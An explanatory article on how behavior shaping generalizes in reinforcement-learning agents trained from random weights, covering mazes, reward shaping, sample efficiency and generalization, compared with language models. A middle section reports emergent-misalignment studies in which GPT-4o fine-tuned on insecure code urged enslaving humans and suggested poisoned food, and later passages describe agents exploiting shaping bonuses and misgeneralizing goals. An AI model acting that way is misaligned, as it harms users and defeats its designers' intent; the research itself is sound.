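# How behavior shaping generalizes in reinforcement-learning agents trained from scratch

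## What is an agent trained from scratch, and what is it compared with?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, learns by acting on its *environment* and receiving a numerical score for what follows. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go and video games, to teach simulated robots to walk and, more recently, to adjust how chatbots behave. In many of these projects, the agent starts with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers (its weights) are set at random. Such an agent learns all its abilities from its own attempts.

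Chatbots are built from a network already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. A small amount of further training can change a chatbot's behavior in situations unrelated to that training. One leading explanation is that the further training selects a character the network had already learned to portray. An agent that starts with random weights has learned no such characters, so it is useful for testing how much of the effect comes from the further training and how much from what the network learned beforehand.

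### A maze and a piece of cheese

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. The games are *procedurally generated*, meaning that an algorithm creates each level, so a researcher can train an agent on some levels and test it on others it has never seen. One of the games is a maze with a piece of cheese in it.

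At each step, the agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel color image of the maze and picks one of 15 actions, some of which do nothing in a given game. An *environment step* is one action and its result, and an agent's experience is usually counted in these steps. An *episode* is one attempt at a maze, which ends when the agent reaches the cheese or runs out of time. After each step, the environment returns a number called the *reward*. In the simplest setup, the reward is positive for reaching the cheese and zero for every other step.

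An agent's *policy* is the rule that turns pictures into actions. Here it is a neural network that takes in the picture and outputs a probability for each action, written π(a | s) for action a in situation s, and the agent draws its next move from those probabilities. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) analyzes one such policy, a network with 3.5 million weights in 15 layers that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During that training the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five block of the maze, so the agent's experience did not distinguish going to the cheese from going to the top-right corner.

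Training tries to make the total reward large. The usual total, the *return*, counts later rewards for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the first step and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a cheese worth 1 point counts for about 0.82 after twenty steps of delay and about 0.37 after a hundred. A short route beats a long one, though nobody wrote a rule about hurrying.

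At first the probabilities are close to equal and the agent wanders. Now and then, the wandering ends at the cheese. The training algorithm keeps a running estimate of the return that it expects from each situation, and it compares what happened with that estimate. Call the difference A. The weights θ then change by a small amount in the direction

A · ∇ log π(a | s),

which makes action a more probable in situation s if things went better than expected and less probable if they went worse. Repeat this over many episodes and the wandering turns into navigation. Cobbe and colleagues use an algorithm named Proximal Policy Optimization, which also limits how far one update can move the policy, and by default they run it for 200 million steps per game, about a day's work for one graphics processor.

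Nobody shows the agent a route, so its only guidance about what to do is the reward, which is a single number. The reward is used only during training, to update the weights. The finished policy maps pictures to moves without it, so what the agent heads for in a new maze depends on what the weights came to encode, which may not be what the designer intended.

### What counts as "from scratch"

An agent *trained from scratch* starts from random weights, with no earlier training on human text, video or recorded play. People still influence what it learns through their design choices, which for the maze agent include the size of the picture, the 15 actions, the reward, the rules that generate the mazes and the layout of the network. The layout makes some things easier to learn than others. The maze policy is a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole picture,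 so a pattern it can detect in one place it can also detect in another. Researchers use the word *prior* for whatever a network already encodes before a given stage of training that affects what it learns next. The maze agent's prior consists only of some assumptions about pictures and contains nothing about mazes, cheese or people.

Some game-playing agents are borderline cases because they begin by imitating recorded human games. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did this before it improved by playing against itself, so it doesn't count as trained from scratch. Its successor AlphaGo Zero does, because it started from random weights and learned only from its own games. Robots whose controllers build on language models also fall outside the definition. Google DeepMind's RT-2, for instance, starts from a network already trained on web text and images,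 and further training teaches it to output movements for a robot arm.

A robot controller that starts from random weights in a simulator counts as trained from scratch, even though engineers wrote the simulated physics. So does an agent that starts from random weights, learns one task, and is then trained on another. It begins the second task with a prior, but that prior comes entirely from its own experience. Most agents that meet the definition work in games and simulators, though some companies now aim to build highly capable systems without human data.

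### What behavior shaping covers

The word "shaping" comes from animal training, where the American psychologist B. F. Skinner used it for a way of teaching an animal something it would hardly ever do unprompted. To get a pigeon to peck at a particular spot, the trainer first gives food for any turn toward the spot, then only for a step toward it, and finally only for the peck. The designer of a learning agent faces the same difficulty. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching the cheese and never reaches it by chance, it gets no reward to learn from.

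*Behavior shaping*, in the broad sense, is any use of rewards, feedback, demonstrations or ordered tasks to bring about a desired behavior. The most basic tool is the reward itself, which the designer sets by deciding what earns points. Designers can also add small rewards for progress toward the real objective, and technical papers often use "reward shaping" to mean only these. Added rewards can backfire. If the agent gets a small reward for every step closer to the cheese and no penalty for steps away from it, it can keep earning reward by moving back and forth until the episode ends.

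A neat piece of algebra closes that loophole. Give each situation s a score Φ(s), for instance minus the distance to the cheese, and let the added reward for moving from s to s′ be γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over an episode of T steps the discounted payments cancel in pairs and leave only

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the score is zero wherever an episode ends, the whole sum equals −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The added rewards can speed up learning, but they cannot change which policy is best.

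When a behavior is easy to recognize but hard to define in code, such as a graceful backflip, designers use human feedback. People watch two short clips of the agent and pick the better one, a second network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. An agent shaped this way can still count as trained from scratch, because it receives the human judgments as scores during training, not as prior knowledge.

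Designers can also choose the order of tasks, called a curriculum, such as small mazes before large ones. Training on varied levels can have a similar effect even without a chosen order. Cobbe and colleagues found that in many of their games, once the number of training levels passed a certain point, adding more improved agents' scores on those levels, the reverse of the usual pattern in machine learning. They attributed this to an "implicit curriculum" in the distribution of levels. The last method is demonstration, although an agent that starts from human demonstrations is no longer trained from scratch.

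### How a language model becomes an assistant

A language model is trained in two stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict how a piece of text continues, using a vast collection of books, news articles, code and forum conversations. In *post-training*, which is much smaller, developers give it dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the weights so that the assistant's replies come closer to what they want. They may train the network to imitate sample replies (supervised fine-tuning) or score its replies and train it on the scores (reinforcement learning). These methods overlap with those used to shape the maze agent, but the maze agent starts without pretraining.

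In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI showed how much this can matter when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, to write insecure code. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes a training set of 6,000 examples, each a request for code followed by a reply with an unlabeled security hole. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also wrote that AI should enslave humans and suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to a user tired of her husband. It gave clearly malicious answers 20% of the time on a selection of open questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers named the effect *emergent misalignment*. The field uses "misalignment" for conduct at odds with what people intend.

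The control experiments carry most of the argument, and The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler and want to harm humans* sets out several of them:

- With the same requests but secure code in the replies, the model showed no misalignment.
- With the same insecure replies but requests reworded so that users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, misalignment again failed to appear.
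- A "jailbroken" model, one trained to comply with harmful requests, behaved differently: it refused such requests much less often than the insecure-code model, yet it showed less misalignment on several other tests.
- With 500 distinct examples in place of 6,000, there was little misalignment.

In the teaching control, the network learned to produce the same replies, including the holes, and only the reason for producing them was different.

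Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned that observation into a technique. They added a short instruction requesting the unwanted trait before every training example, then removed it for testing. In a toy case, all the training replies were in Spanish and in capitals. A model trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" answered in English when tested, often in capitals. With "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the insecure code, the model still learned to write insecure code but did not pick up most of the broader malice. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the bad behavior had no effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the replies less surprising to the model, which reduces the pressure on the network to change broadly.

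*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) repeated the teaching control on GPT-4.1 and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When the same questions were wrapped in classroom phrasing like that of the training set, 7.1% of answers were misaligned, while a model trained on secure code stayed near zero under both conditions. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect (0.3%). So the request for bad code mostly stops misalignment from spreading, but in at least one model some misalignment still appears when prompts resemble the training data.

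The effect also occurs outside code and imitation learning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) built training sets of 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on wrong answers in any one field produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers to the same questions did not. They then trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and misalignment spread there too. A score provides far less information than a written example, and Wang and colleagues take the result as a hint that training taps something the model already represents. If reinforcement learning can cause this kind of change in a language model, then the training method alone doesn't explain the difference between the language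 model and the maze agent.

### The persona selection model

Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic named the leading explanation in *The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026), which makes two claims. The first is that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many *personas*, characters that appear in its training text, whether real people, fictional people, or real or fictional AI systems. It learns this because predicting how a speech or a forum quarrel will continue requires some model of the person speaking. The second is that post-training refines the network's model of one such character, the Assistant, and that users are mainly interacting with that character. Marks and colleagues don't claim the idea is original, and they are unsure how complete it is.

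According to the model, training on an example with input x and output y should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x. Someone who adds security holes to code without saying so is more likely than others to be malicious, so training on such code should also make the Assistant say other things that malicious people say. The prediction is different if a teacher asked for the insecure code, because someone who writes it is then just being helpful.

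Marks and colleagues describe training as weighting hypotheses about the Assistant up or down. A toy calculation with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose the network initially gives a careful Assistant 1,000 times the probability of a malicious one, and that a careful character would leave an unmentioned hole in the code 5% of the time and a malicious one 50%. Each example with such a hole then multiplies the odds of malice by ten, so after three examples the two characters are equally probable. If the user asks for insecure code, both characters supply it nearly every time, so the multiplier is 1 and 6,000 examples leave the odds unchanged. Real networks change much more slowly. Five hundred examples had little effect, and after 6,000 most answers were still benign. But the direction of change in the calculation fits both the main experiment and the teaching control.

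Marks and colleagues point out that post-training could have built the Assistant from nothing, rather than from the stock of characters, with internal representations unrelated to those for people in the training text. They cite evidence that it did not. The best-known piece is from Wang and colleagues, who used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate, often interpretable features. Out of 2.1 million features, they found one that controls emergent misalignment most strongly. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down suppressed misbehavior in the fine-tuned models. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that the pretraining text that activates this feature most is quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a war criminal and a fictional villain. It also reports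 that 120 examples of secure code, a fiftieth of the number in the original training set, returned the insecure-code model to 0% misalignment. One would expect this if the model had never lost the helpful Assistant, though Dubiński and colleagues still found traces of misalignment under coding cues after 10,000 benign examples.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from nearby data rather than a switch to an evil persona. They measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the harmful training examples inside the network before the harmful training. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, prompts closer to those examples got more malicious answers after the training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Recasting the same training content from advice into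 code, or the reverse, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average. When they instead instructed models to act evil, the link with distance disappeared on average.

Their evidence counts against the simplest version of the persona explanation, in which a single villainous character takes over in every context. It is less decisive against a version in which training shifts the character more in some contexts than in others. In one of the four models they tested, instructing the model to act as a villain produced the same link with distance as fine-tuning did. The evidence also doesn't reduce the role of the prior, because the distances that predict the damage are measured in a space the network learned before it saw any harmful examples.

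A more direct way to test the prior is to change it and keep the rest of the training fixed. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models of 6.9 billion weights on different mixtures of writing about AI, then tested them on scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered that to 31%. Adding synthetic stories and articles about misbehaving AI, about 1% of the training text, raised it to 51%, while adding the same amount about well-behaved AI cut it to 9%. On questions with no matching documents in the training text, the stories about well-behaved AI also helped, lowering the rate from 40% to 6%, but those about misbehaving AI made no difference. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful,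 harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, against 9% for the model pretrained with stories about well-behaved AI. However, answering multiple-choice questions about an imaginary AI is very different from acting in a real situation. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested whether the effect carries over, by training a model the size of o4-mini on about 230,000 of the same documents, good or bad, between pretraining and a reasoning-focused post-training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. In realistic chats and in tests where the model acts on its own, good and bad documents made no consistent difference, and further reinforcement learning mattered more. What a language model reads about AI does affect its later answers, then, but the effect of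 these documents weakens as the tests become less like them.

These experiments all reweigh, amplify or suppress something that pretraining had put into the network. The maze agent had no pretraining. It started with random weights and trained for some millions of steps in corridors, so rewarding it for reaching cheese could not favor an existing helpful character, and a badly chosen reward could not bring out an existing malicious one. What does shaping do when there is no such prior?

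## How much experience does it take to shape an agent from scratch?

Training an agent from random weights usually takes far more experience than a person could gather in a lifetime. DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it played 44 million games to learn chess. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero needed nine hours because 5,000 specialized processors ran the games in parallel.

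OpenAI Five used even more experience to learn Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map for around 45 minutes. It beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. OpenAI (2019) put its training at about 45,000 years of play, completed in ten months by running many copies of the game at once. The agent acts 7.5 times per second of game time, so this is roughly ten trillion environment steps. It needed part of this experience because its training setup kept changing. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the team changed the game version, the inputs or the network more than twenty times during training. When the team trained a new agent on the final setup, it needed about a fifth of the computing and won over 98% of its games against the original.

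Newer algorithms need much less experience than that for some tasks. A standard test uses 57 games for the Atari 2600 console and allows an agent 200 million video frames per game, or about 39 days of play. A later test, Atari100k, uses 26 of the games and allows 400,000 frames, or about two hours. Agents generally score lower after two hours of play than after 39 days, so this 500-fold cut doesn't mean that they can reach the same skill with 500 times less experience. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) make a closer comparison in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. On 30 tasks in three-dimensional environments, their algorithm DreamerV3 scored higher after 100 million frames than two earlier agents had after a billion steps.

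DreamerV3 was also the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data or a curriculum. Each episode takes place in a newly generated world and lasts up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes, and the agent has to obtain 12 items in sequence, ending with a diamond. Every trained copy found diamonds within 100 million steps, about 58 days of nonstop play. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, but they have already spent many hours in the game and knew what wood, stone and tools were before they first played.

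| Agent | Task | Experience in training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, standard Atari limit | One Atari game | 200 million frames (about 39 days of play) | Hafner and colleagues |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Chess | 44 million games | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Shogi | 24 million games | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Go | 21 million games | Silver and colleagues |
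| OpenAI Five, 2018–2019 | Dota 2 | About 45,000 years of play | OpenAI |
| DreamerV3, 2023 | Diamonds in Minecraft | 100 million steps (about 58 days of play) | Hafner and colleagues |
| DreamerV3, Atari100k limit | One Atari game | 400,000 frames (about 2 hours of play) | Hafner and colleagues |

The table's totals leave out simulated practice. Before each move in training, AlphaZero explores 800 simulated continuations using the exact rules of the game. DreamerV3 does much of its practice inside a simulation that it has learned.

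### Why learning from reward is slow

An agent with random weights acts at random, so it has to find a reward by chance before it can learn from one. Suppose reaching the reward takes ten particular moves in a row, with four options each time. A random agent succeeds about once in a million (4¹⁰) attempts. Now suppose the designer adds a reward after every second move. The agent needs about 16 attempts to find each of the five rewards, or about 80 in total, if it keeps what it learns at each stage. The Minecraft task works this way, with a reward for each of the 12 items, the last of which is the diamond.

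It's also hard to trace a late reward back to the actions that earned it. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20,000 steps. Berner and colleagues' baseline runs used a discount factor γ of about 0.9993, which shrinks a reward 20,000 steps away to less than a millionth of its value. If winning were the only reward, an agent trained with that setting would learn almost nothing about its opening moves from the result.

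Many algorithms then discard their experience after one use. OpenAI Five learned with Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm from the Procgen experiments, which improves a policy using data from that policy's own recent actions. Data from an older version of the policy can push the update in the wrong direction. Berner and colleagues found that using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and that using it eight times could prevent the agent from ever becoming competent.

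DreamerV3 learns more from each step. It uses stored experience to train a *world model*, a network that predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will get after a given action. The policy then trains on 16-step sequences generated by the world model, while another network estimates the rewards beyond that point. Hafner and colleagues found that larger networks and more training updates per step both reduced the experience needed to reach the same level, so extra computation in effect replaces some of the experience.

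### How much can a reward tell the agent?

The philosopher Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a language model gets from text and from reward. He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. During pretraining, the model predicts the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) and then learns which of about 100,000 possible tokens was correct, which gives it at most about 16 bits. The next token becomes less surprising as the model improves, and Ord estimates that it supplies about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

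Reinforcement learning provides much less information per token. A model learning to solve hard math problems may write over 10,000 tokens before it gets a pass-or-fail grade, which provides at most one bit, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. On tasks that take a million tokens, the grade provides at most a millionth of a bit per token.

The calculation for reward is sound. If an agent passes with probability p, its grade carries on average

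H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 when p is 0.5, about 0.08 when p is 0.01 and about 0.01 when p is 0.001. Ord notes in a footnote that very easy and very hard tasks teach less, and this is a serious problem for an agent that starts from random weights, because at first it almost always fails. Playing against itself gets an agent around the problem. Its opponent is always about as good as it is, so it wins about half the time whatever its level.

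Ord's evidence for the figure of 3 bits per token in pretraining is weaker. He assumes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² weights, which could hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and that it trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which gives about 3 bits per token. But OpenAI hasn't published either number, and the calculation measures only the network's capacity, which may be much more than the information it holds. Still, the error would have to be huge to close a millionfold gap. Ord points out that the network would have to hold less than one bit of information for every 100,000 weights.

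The argument needs more care for game-playing agents, because they learn from more than reward. Every image shows an agent something about how its world works. To test how much this matters, Hafner and colleagues stopped certain signals from shaping DreamerV3's internal model of the world. In one version they blocked the signal from predicting rewards and returns, and in another the signal from reconstructing images. Across 14 tasks, performance depended mainly on the image signal. AlphaZero also learns from more than the results of its games. A chess result (win, draw or loss) holds at most 1.6 bits, so all 44 million results would fit in 9 megabytes. But in every position, AlphaZero's search also produces a probability for each move, which the network learns to match. The search computes these probabilities from the rules and the network's own evaluations, using a lot of computation.

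So Ord's limit applies to how much an agent can learn from reward about what its designer wants, not to how quickly it can learn how its world works. Ord also cautions that bits differ in value, since knowing whether you solved a task is nearly always useful and the wording of a hasty online comment seldom is. He guesses that reinforcement learning produces great skill within a narrow area and pretraining produces breadth.

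In a follow-up, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that language models need 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning computation to match the gain from 100 times more computation at the time of answering. Low information per token can't explain this by itself. If reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less efficient than pretraining, every gain would take 10,000 times more computation, but the computation needed for each further gain would grow no faster. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also describes the data on how reinforcement learning scales as thin.

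Counting bits helps explain why a language model can change so much after so little training. Picking one option from a thousand takes 10 bits, and picking one from a million takes 20. If pretraining has taught a network many characters, later training only needs to supply enough information to pick one, and the 6,000 examples of insecure code contain far more than 20 bits. The maze agent has nothing to pick from until it has learned to tell walls from corridors and find its way around.

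### Adding rewards without changing the goal

An agent rewarded for progress can learn to collect the reward repeatedly without reaching its goal. In the 1990s, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist with a bonus for moving toward a target and no penalty for moving away. The cyclist learned to ride in small circles near the start.

Suppose the maze agent starts in a straight corridor, ten squares from a piece of cheese worth 1 point, and gets a bonus of 0.1 for every step toward the cheese. With γ = 0.99, walking straight there earns 0.96 in discounted bonuses and 0.91 for the cheese, a total of 1.87. If there is no time limit, the agent can instead pace forward and back forever, getting the bonus on every second step, for a total of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 5.03. Pacing earns more than twice as much as walking to the cheese, so a better learning algorithm would only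 make the agent pace more reliably.

The remedy described earlier, a bonus computed from a score Φ, is the work of Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who published it in 1999. They call the score a potential and write the bonus as

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Let Φ be −0.1 times the distance to the cheese. From ten squares away, a step forward now earns 0.109 and the step back loses 0.09. If the agent paces back and forth forever, its discounted bonuses total exactly 1. If it walks to the cheese, its bonuses also total exactly 1, and it earns another 0.91 for the cheese. The bonuses no longer favor either choice, so the agent earns more by walking to the cheese.

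The proof that this works in general is short. Let Q(s, a) be the highest expected return available to an agent that takes action a in situation s. It equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

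Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + F(s, s′) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the same equation for an environment that gives a reward of r + F instead of r. The added reward therefore lowers the value of every action in situation s by the same amount, Φ(s), and the best action stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if an added reward doesn't have this form, there is some environment in which it makes the wrong policy the best one.

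The potential still affects how fast the agent learns. Ideally, Φ(s) would equal the best return available from s, so the agent would only need to look one step ahead. A designer who knew those values wouldn't need to train an agent, so in practice designers use a rough guess such as distance to the goal.

Large projects often don't satisfy the theorem's conditions. Berner and colleagues based OpenAI Five's rewards loosely on the theorem, but state that its guarantees don't apply to their version. Their agent earned 5 points for winning, lost 1 when its character died, gained 0.006 for each unit of gold and lost 0.15 for each second in the wrong part of the map. The team chose these amounts at the start, using its knowledge of the game, and changed them little afterwards.

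In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues trained an agent on wins and losses alone. They raised γ to 0.99996 so that, at the first move, a win would still count for about 45% of its value. The agent learned to play much better than a hand-written program, with a skill rating of 155 against about 100, but it needed much more experience than the agent trained with all the rewards. It also seemed to play the opening less well. So an agent can learn a game as complex as Dota 2 without the extra rewards, and their main benefit was faster learning. They may also have had a drawback, since Berner and colleagues think they probably influenced the agent's style of play.

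### Few human judgments, many steps

The experience an agent needs can be much greater than the human guidance it needs. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind measured both for agents whose rewards came from people's choices between pairs of short clips. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the reward-predicting network assigns to two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

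exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

On a set of simulated robot tasks, about 700 comparisons were enough to come close to the results from the programmed reward. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, for which there was no programmed reward, from about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time. The robot practiced for about 70 hours in simulation.

Each comparison provides at most one bit, so the person described the backflip to the robot in at most 900 bits, the storage size of about 113 letters of plain text. The robot needed the 70 hours because it also had to learn how to jump, rotate and land, which it could learn only indirectly from the comparisons. A language model can already write both secure and insecure code before post-training begins, so examples mainly need to show it which kind to write.

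### What does human play save?

Researchers have measured how much human data helps by training agents for the same games with and without recordings of human play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero from random weights for three days, during which it played 4.9 million games against itself. They also trained a network with the same design to predict the moves of expert human players. That network was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. The network trained on human games remained better at predicting human moves, which suggests that AlphaGo Zero had learned a different way of playing.

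That comparison involved a network that only imitated people. AlphaGo Master is a better test of human play as a starting point, because it learned from human games first and then improved by playing against itself. It had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11, so starting with human games gave no lasting advantage. We can't tell from this result whether those games held AlphaGo Master back, because it also used input features that people had designed by hand.

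Two players who move at random will still finish a game of Go and produce a winner, so an agent learning without human examples gets useful results from the beginning. The agent also has the exact rules, which let it search ahead. StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game, has neither advantage. A player has to gather resources, put up buildings and train soldiers in a sensible order for several minutes before a useful attack is possible, and random actions almost never achieve that.

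DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top level of StarCraft II in 2019, began by imitating recorded human games. Imitation alone made it better than about 84% of ranked players. It then played against a league of other agents, and the final version was better than 99.8% of ranked players. Berner and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning still used statistics from human games. In experiments that removed parts of the system, an agent trained without any human data was far weaker than the full version.

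OpenAI Five reached the level of world champions in a game of similar complexity without imitating anyone, but it needed 45,000 years of play. Its training used data from human games only to vary the items that its characters bought. Its designers still provided knowledge in other ways, including the detailed rewards and fixed rules for buying items. An agent that starts from random weights may therefore depend heavily on human knowledge through its rewards and hand-written rules.

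Results in Minecraft show how much the value of a prior also depends on the algorithm. In 2022, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published Video PreTraining, which trained a network on about 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing. Most of these videos don't record which keys the player pressed, so a second network inferred the actions. After reinforcement learning, the agent could make diamond tools. The team described such tasks as impossible to learn from scratch by reinforcement learning, and their own attempt from random weights earned almost no reward. Less than a year later, DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds from scratch. Hafner and colleagues report that it trained on one graphics processor for nine days, compared with 720 processors for nine days for Video PreTraining.

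DreamerV3, however, had an easier version of the task. Video PreTraining controlled the game with a mouse and keyboard, while DreamerV3 used a simpler set of actions from a research competition. Hafner and colleagues also made blocks easier to break, because an agent that picks its actions partly at random struggles to hold a key down long enough to break them. Researchers still rely on human play to train agents that use a mouse and keyboard. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduces Dreamer 4, a successor that learns from recordings of people playing Minecraft and then improves by reinforcement learning inside its own world model.

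In StarCraft II and Minecraft, learning from human play helps mostly early in training. An agent that has learned from people already gathers wood or builds an army, so it reaches rewards that an agent acting at random would almost never find. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen this useful behavior, as it does in a language model after pretraining.

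## Does a trained skill survive new levels, altered games and the physical world?

An agent can practice for the equivalent of thousands of years and still fail when the situation changes slightly. Researchers often missed such failures because they tested most agents in the environments where they had trained them. An agent that scores well on an Atari game after training on it for 200 million frames may have learned how the game works, or only what to do on the screens it kept seeing.

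To find out which, researchers train an agent in one set of conditions and test it in another with no further training, which they call a *zero-shot* test. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the *generalization gap* as the difference in average return R:

gap(π) = R(π, training conditions) − R(π, test conditions).

In Procgen the conditions are levels, and for a robot they might be floors with different amounts of friction. A small gap between training and test scores isn't always a good sign. An agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero because it does equally badly everywhere. An agent that solves 95% of its training levels and 75% of new ones has a gap of 20 points, but it does better on new levels than an agent that solves 60% of both. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging agents mainly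 by their test scores. The gap is useful as extra information, for instance when it matters most that an agent does not do much worse in use than in training.

New levels from the algorithm that generated the training levels are the mildest test. Altered games and real robots are *out of distribution*, meaning that training would not have produced those conditions.

### How many levels does an agent need?

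Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the generalization gap in CoinRun, a platform game that later became part of Procgen. The agent starts at the left end of a level, must avoid obstacles that kill it on contact, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin at the right end. Because the coin is always there, a high score shows that the agent can cross the level, but not whether it is seeking the coin or the right-hand wall.

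Each agent trained for 256 million environment steps. The training sets ranged from 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent trained on an unlimited supply, from which it encountered about two million different levels. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by two network designs, a small one with three convolutional layers and a deeper one.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
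|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly every level they had practiced and failed on a third of the new ones. The deeper network needed 4,000 levels to bring the gap between its success rates on practiced and new levels below two percentage points, and the small one needed 16,000. The choice of network mattered a lot with 4,000 levels but not with 100, so a better network helped only once the training levels were varied enough.

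The number of training levels an agent needs to generalize also depends on the game. Cobbe and colleagues built a maze game in which the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of squares around it and has to remember where it has been. An agent trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. With 32,000 training mazes, the gap between training and new mazes was still more than five points, and it disappeared at 128,000. In their later Procgen study, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

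The Procgen study also trained agents without any variety, having them play the levels in a fixed order and move on only after completing one, much as in an Atari game. In most of the games, the agents became competent on the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers then put the levels in random order, the agents' scores showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the game.

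Some techniques improve an agent's scores on new levels without adding training levels. In CoinRun, with 500 training levels, one was *image augmentation*, here covering random patches of each picture with randomly colored rectangles so that the network can't depend on any single detail. Penalizing large weights and two other standard methods from image recognition also helped. Combining several of these methods worked only slightly better than using the best one alone, and Cobbe and colleagues suspect that they all address the same underlying cause. The most effective change was to make the agent's behavior more random during training, either by replacing some of its moves with random ones or by rewarding it for spreading its choices more evenly across the possible moves. It isn't obvious why this helps on new levels, since random moves usually lower an agent's score.

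### Why a perfect learner can still fail

In a hypothetical game, a piece of cheese is behind one of two doors. If the agent opens the wrong door, it loses a point and stays where it is. If it opens the right door, the episode ends. The agent trains on two levels, one with red walls and the cheese on the left, the other with blue walls and the cheese on the right. A policy that goes left when the walls are red and right when they are blue never loses a point, so no policy can do better on these levels.

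Suppose the agent is now in a level with green walls, where the cheese is equally likely to be behind either door. Training did not determine what the network does when the walls are green, but say it goes left. If the cheese is on the right, the agent opens the left door again and again, because the picture doesn't change and the policy always chooses the same action for the same picture. With a limit of 100 steps, it loses 100 points in that case and 50 on average. An agent that picked a door at random each time would lose about one point on average, and one that remembered its mistake and switched would lose half a point. All three could follow the wall colors perfectly in training, so the training reward does not favor the two that cope with green walls.

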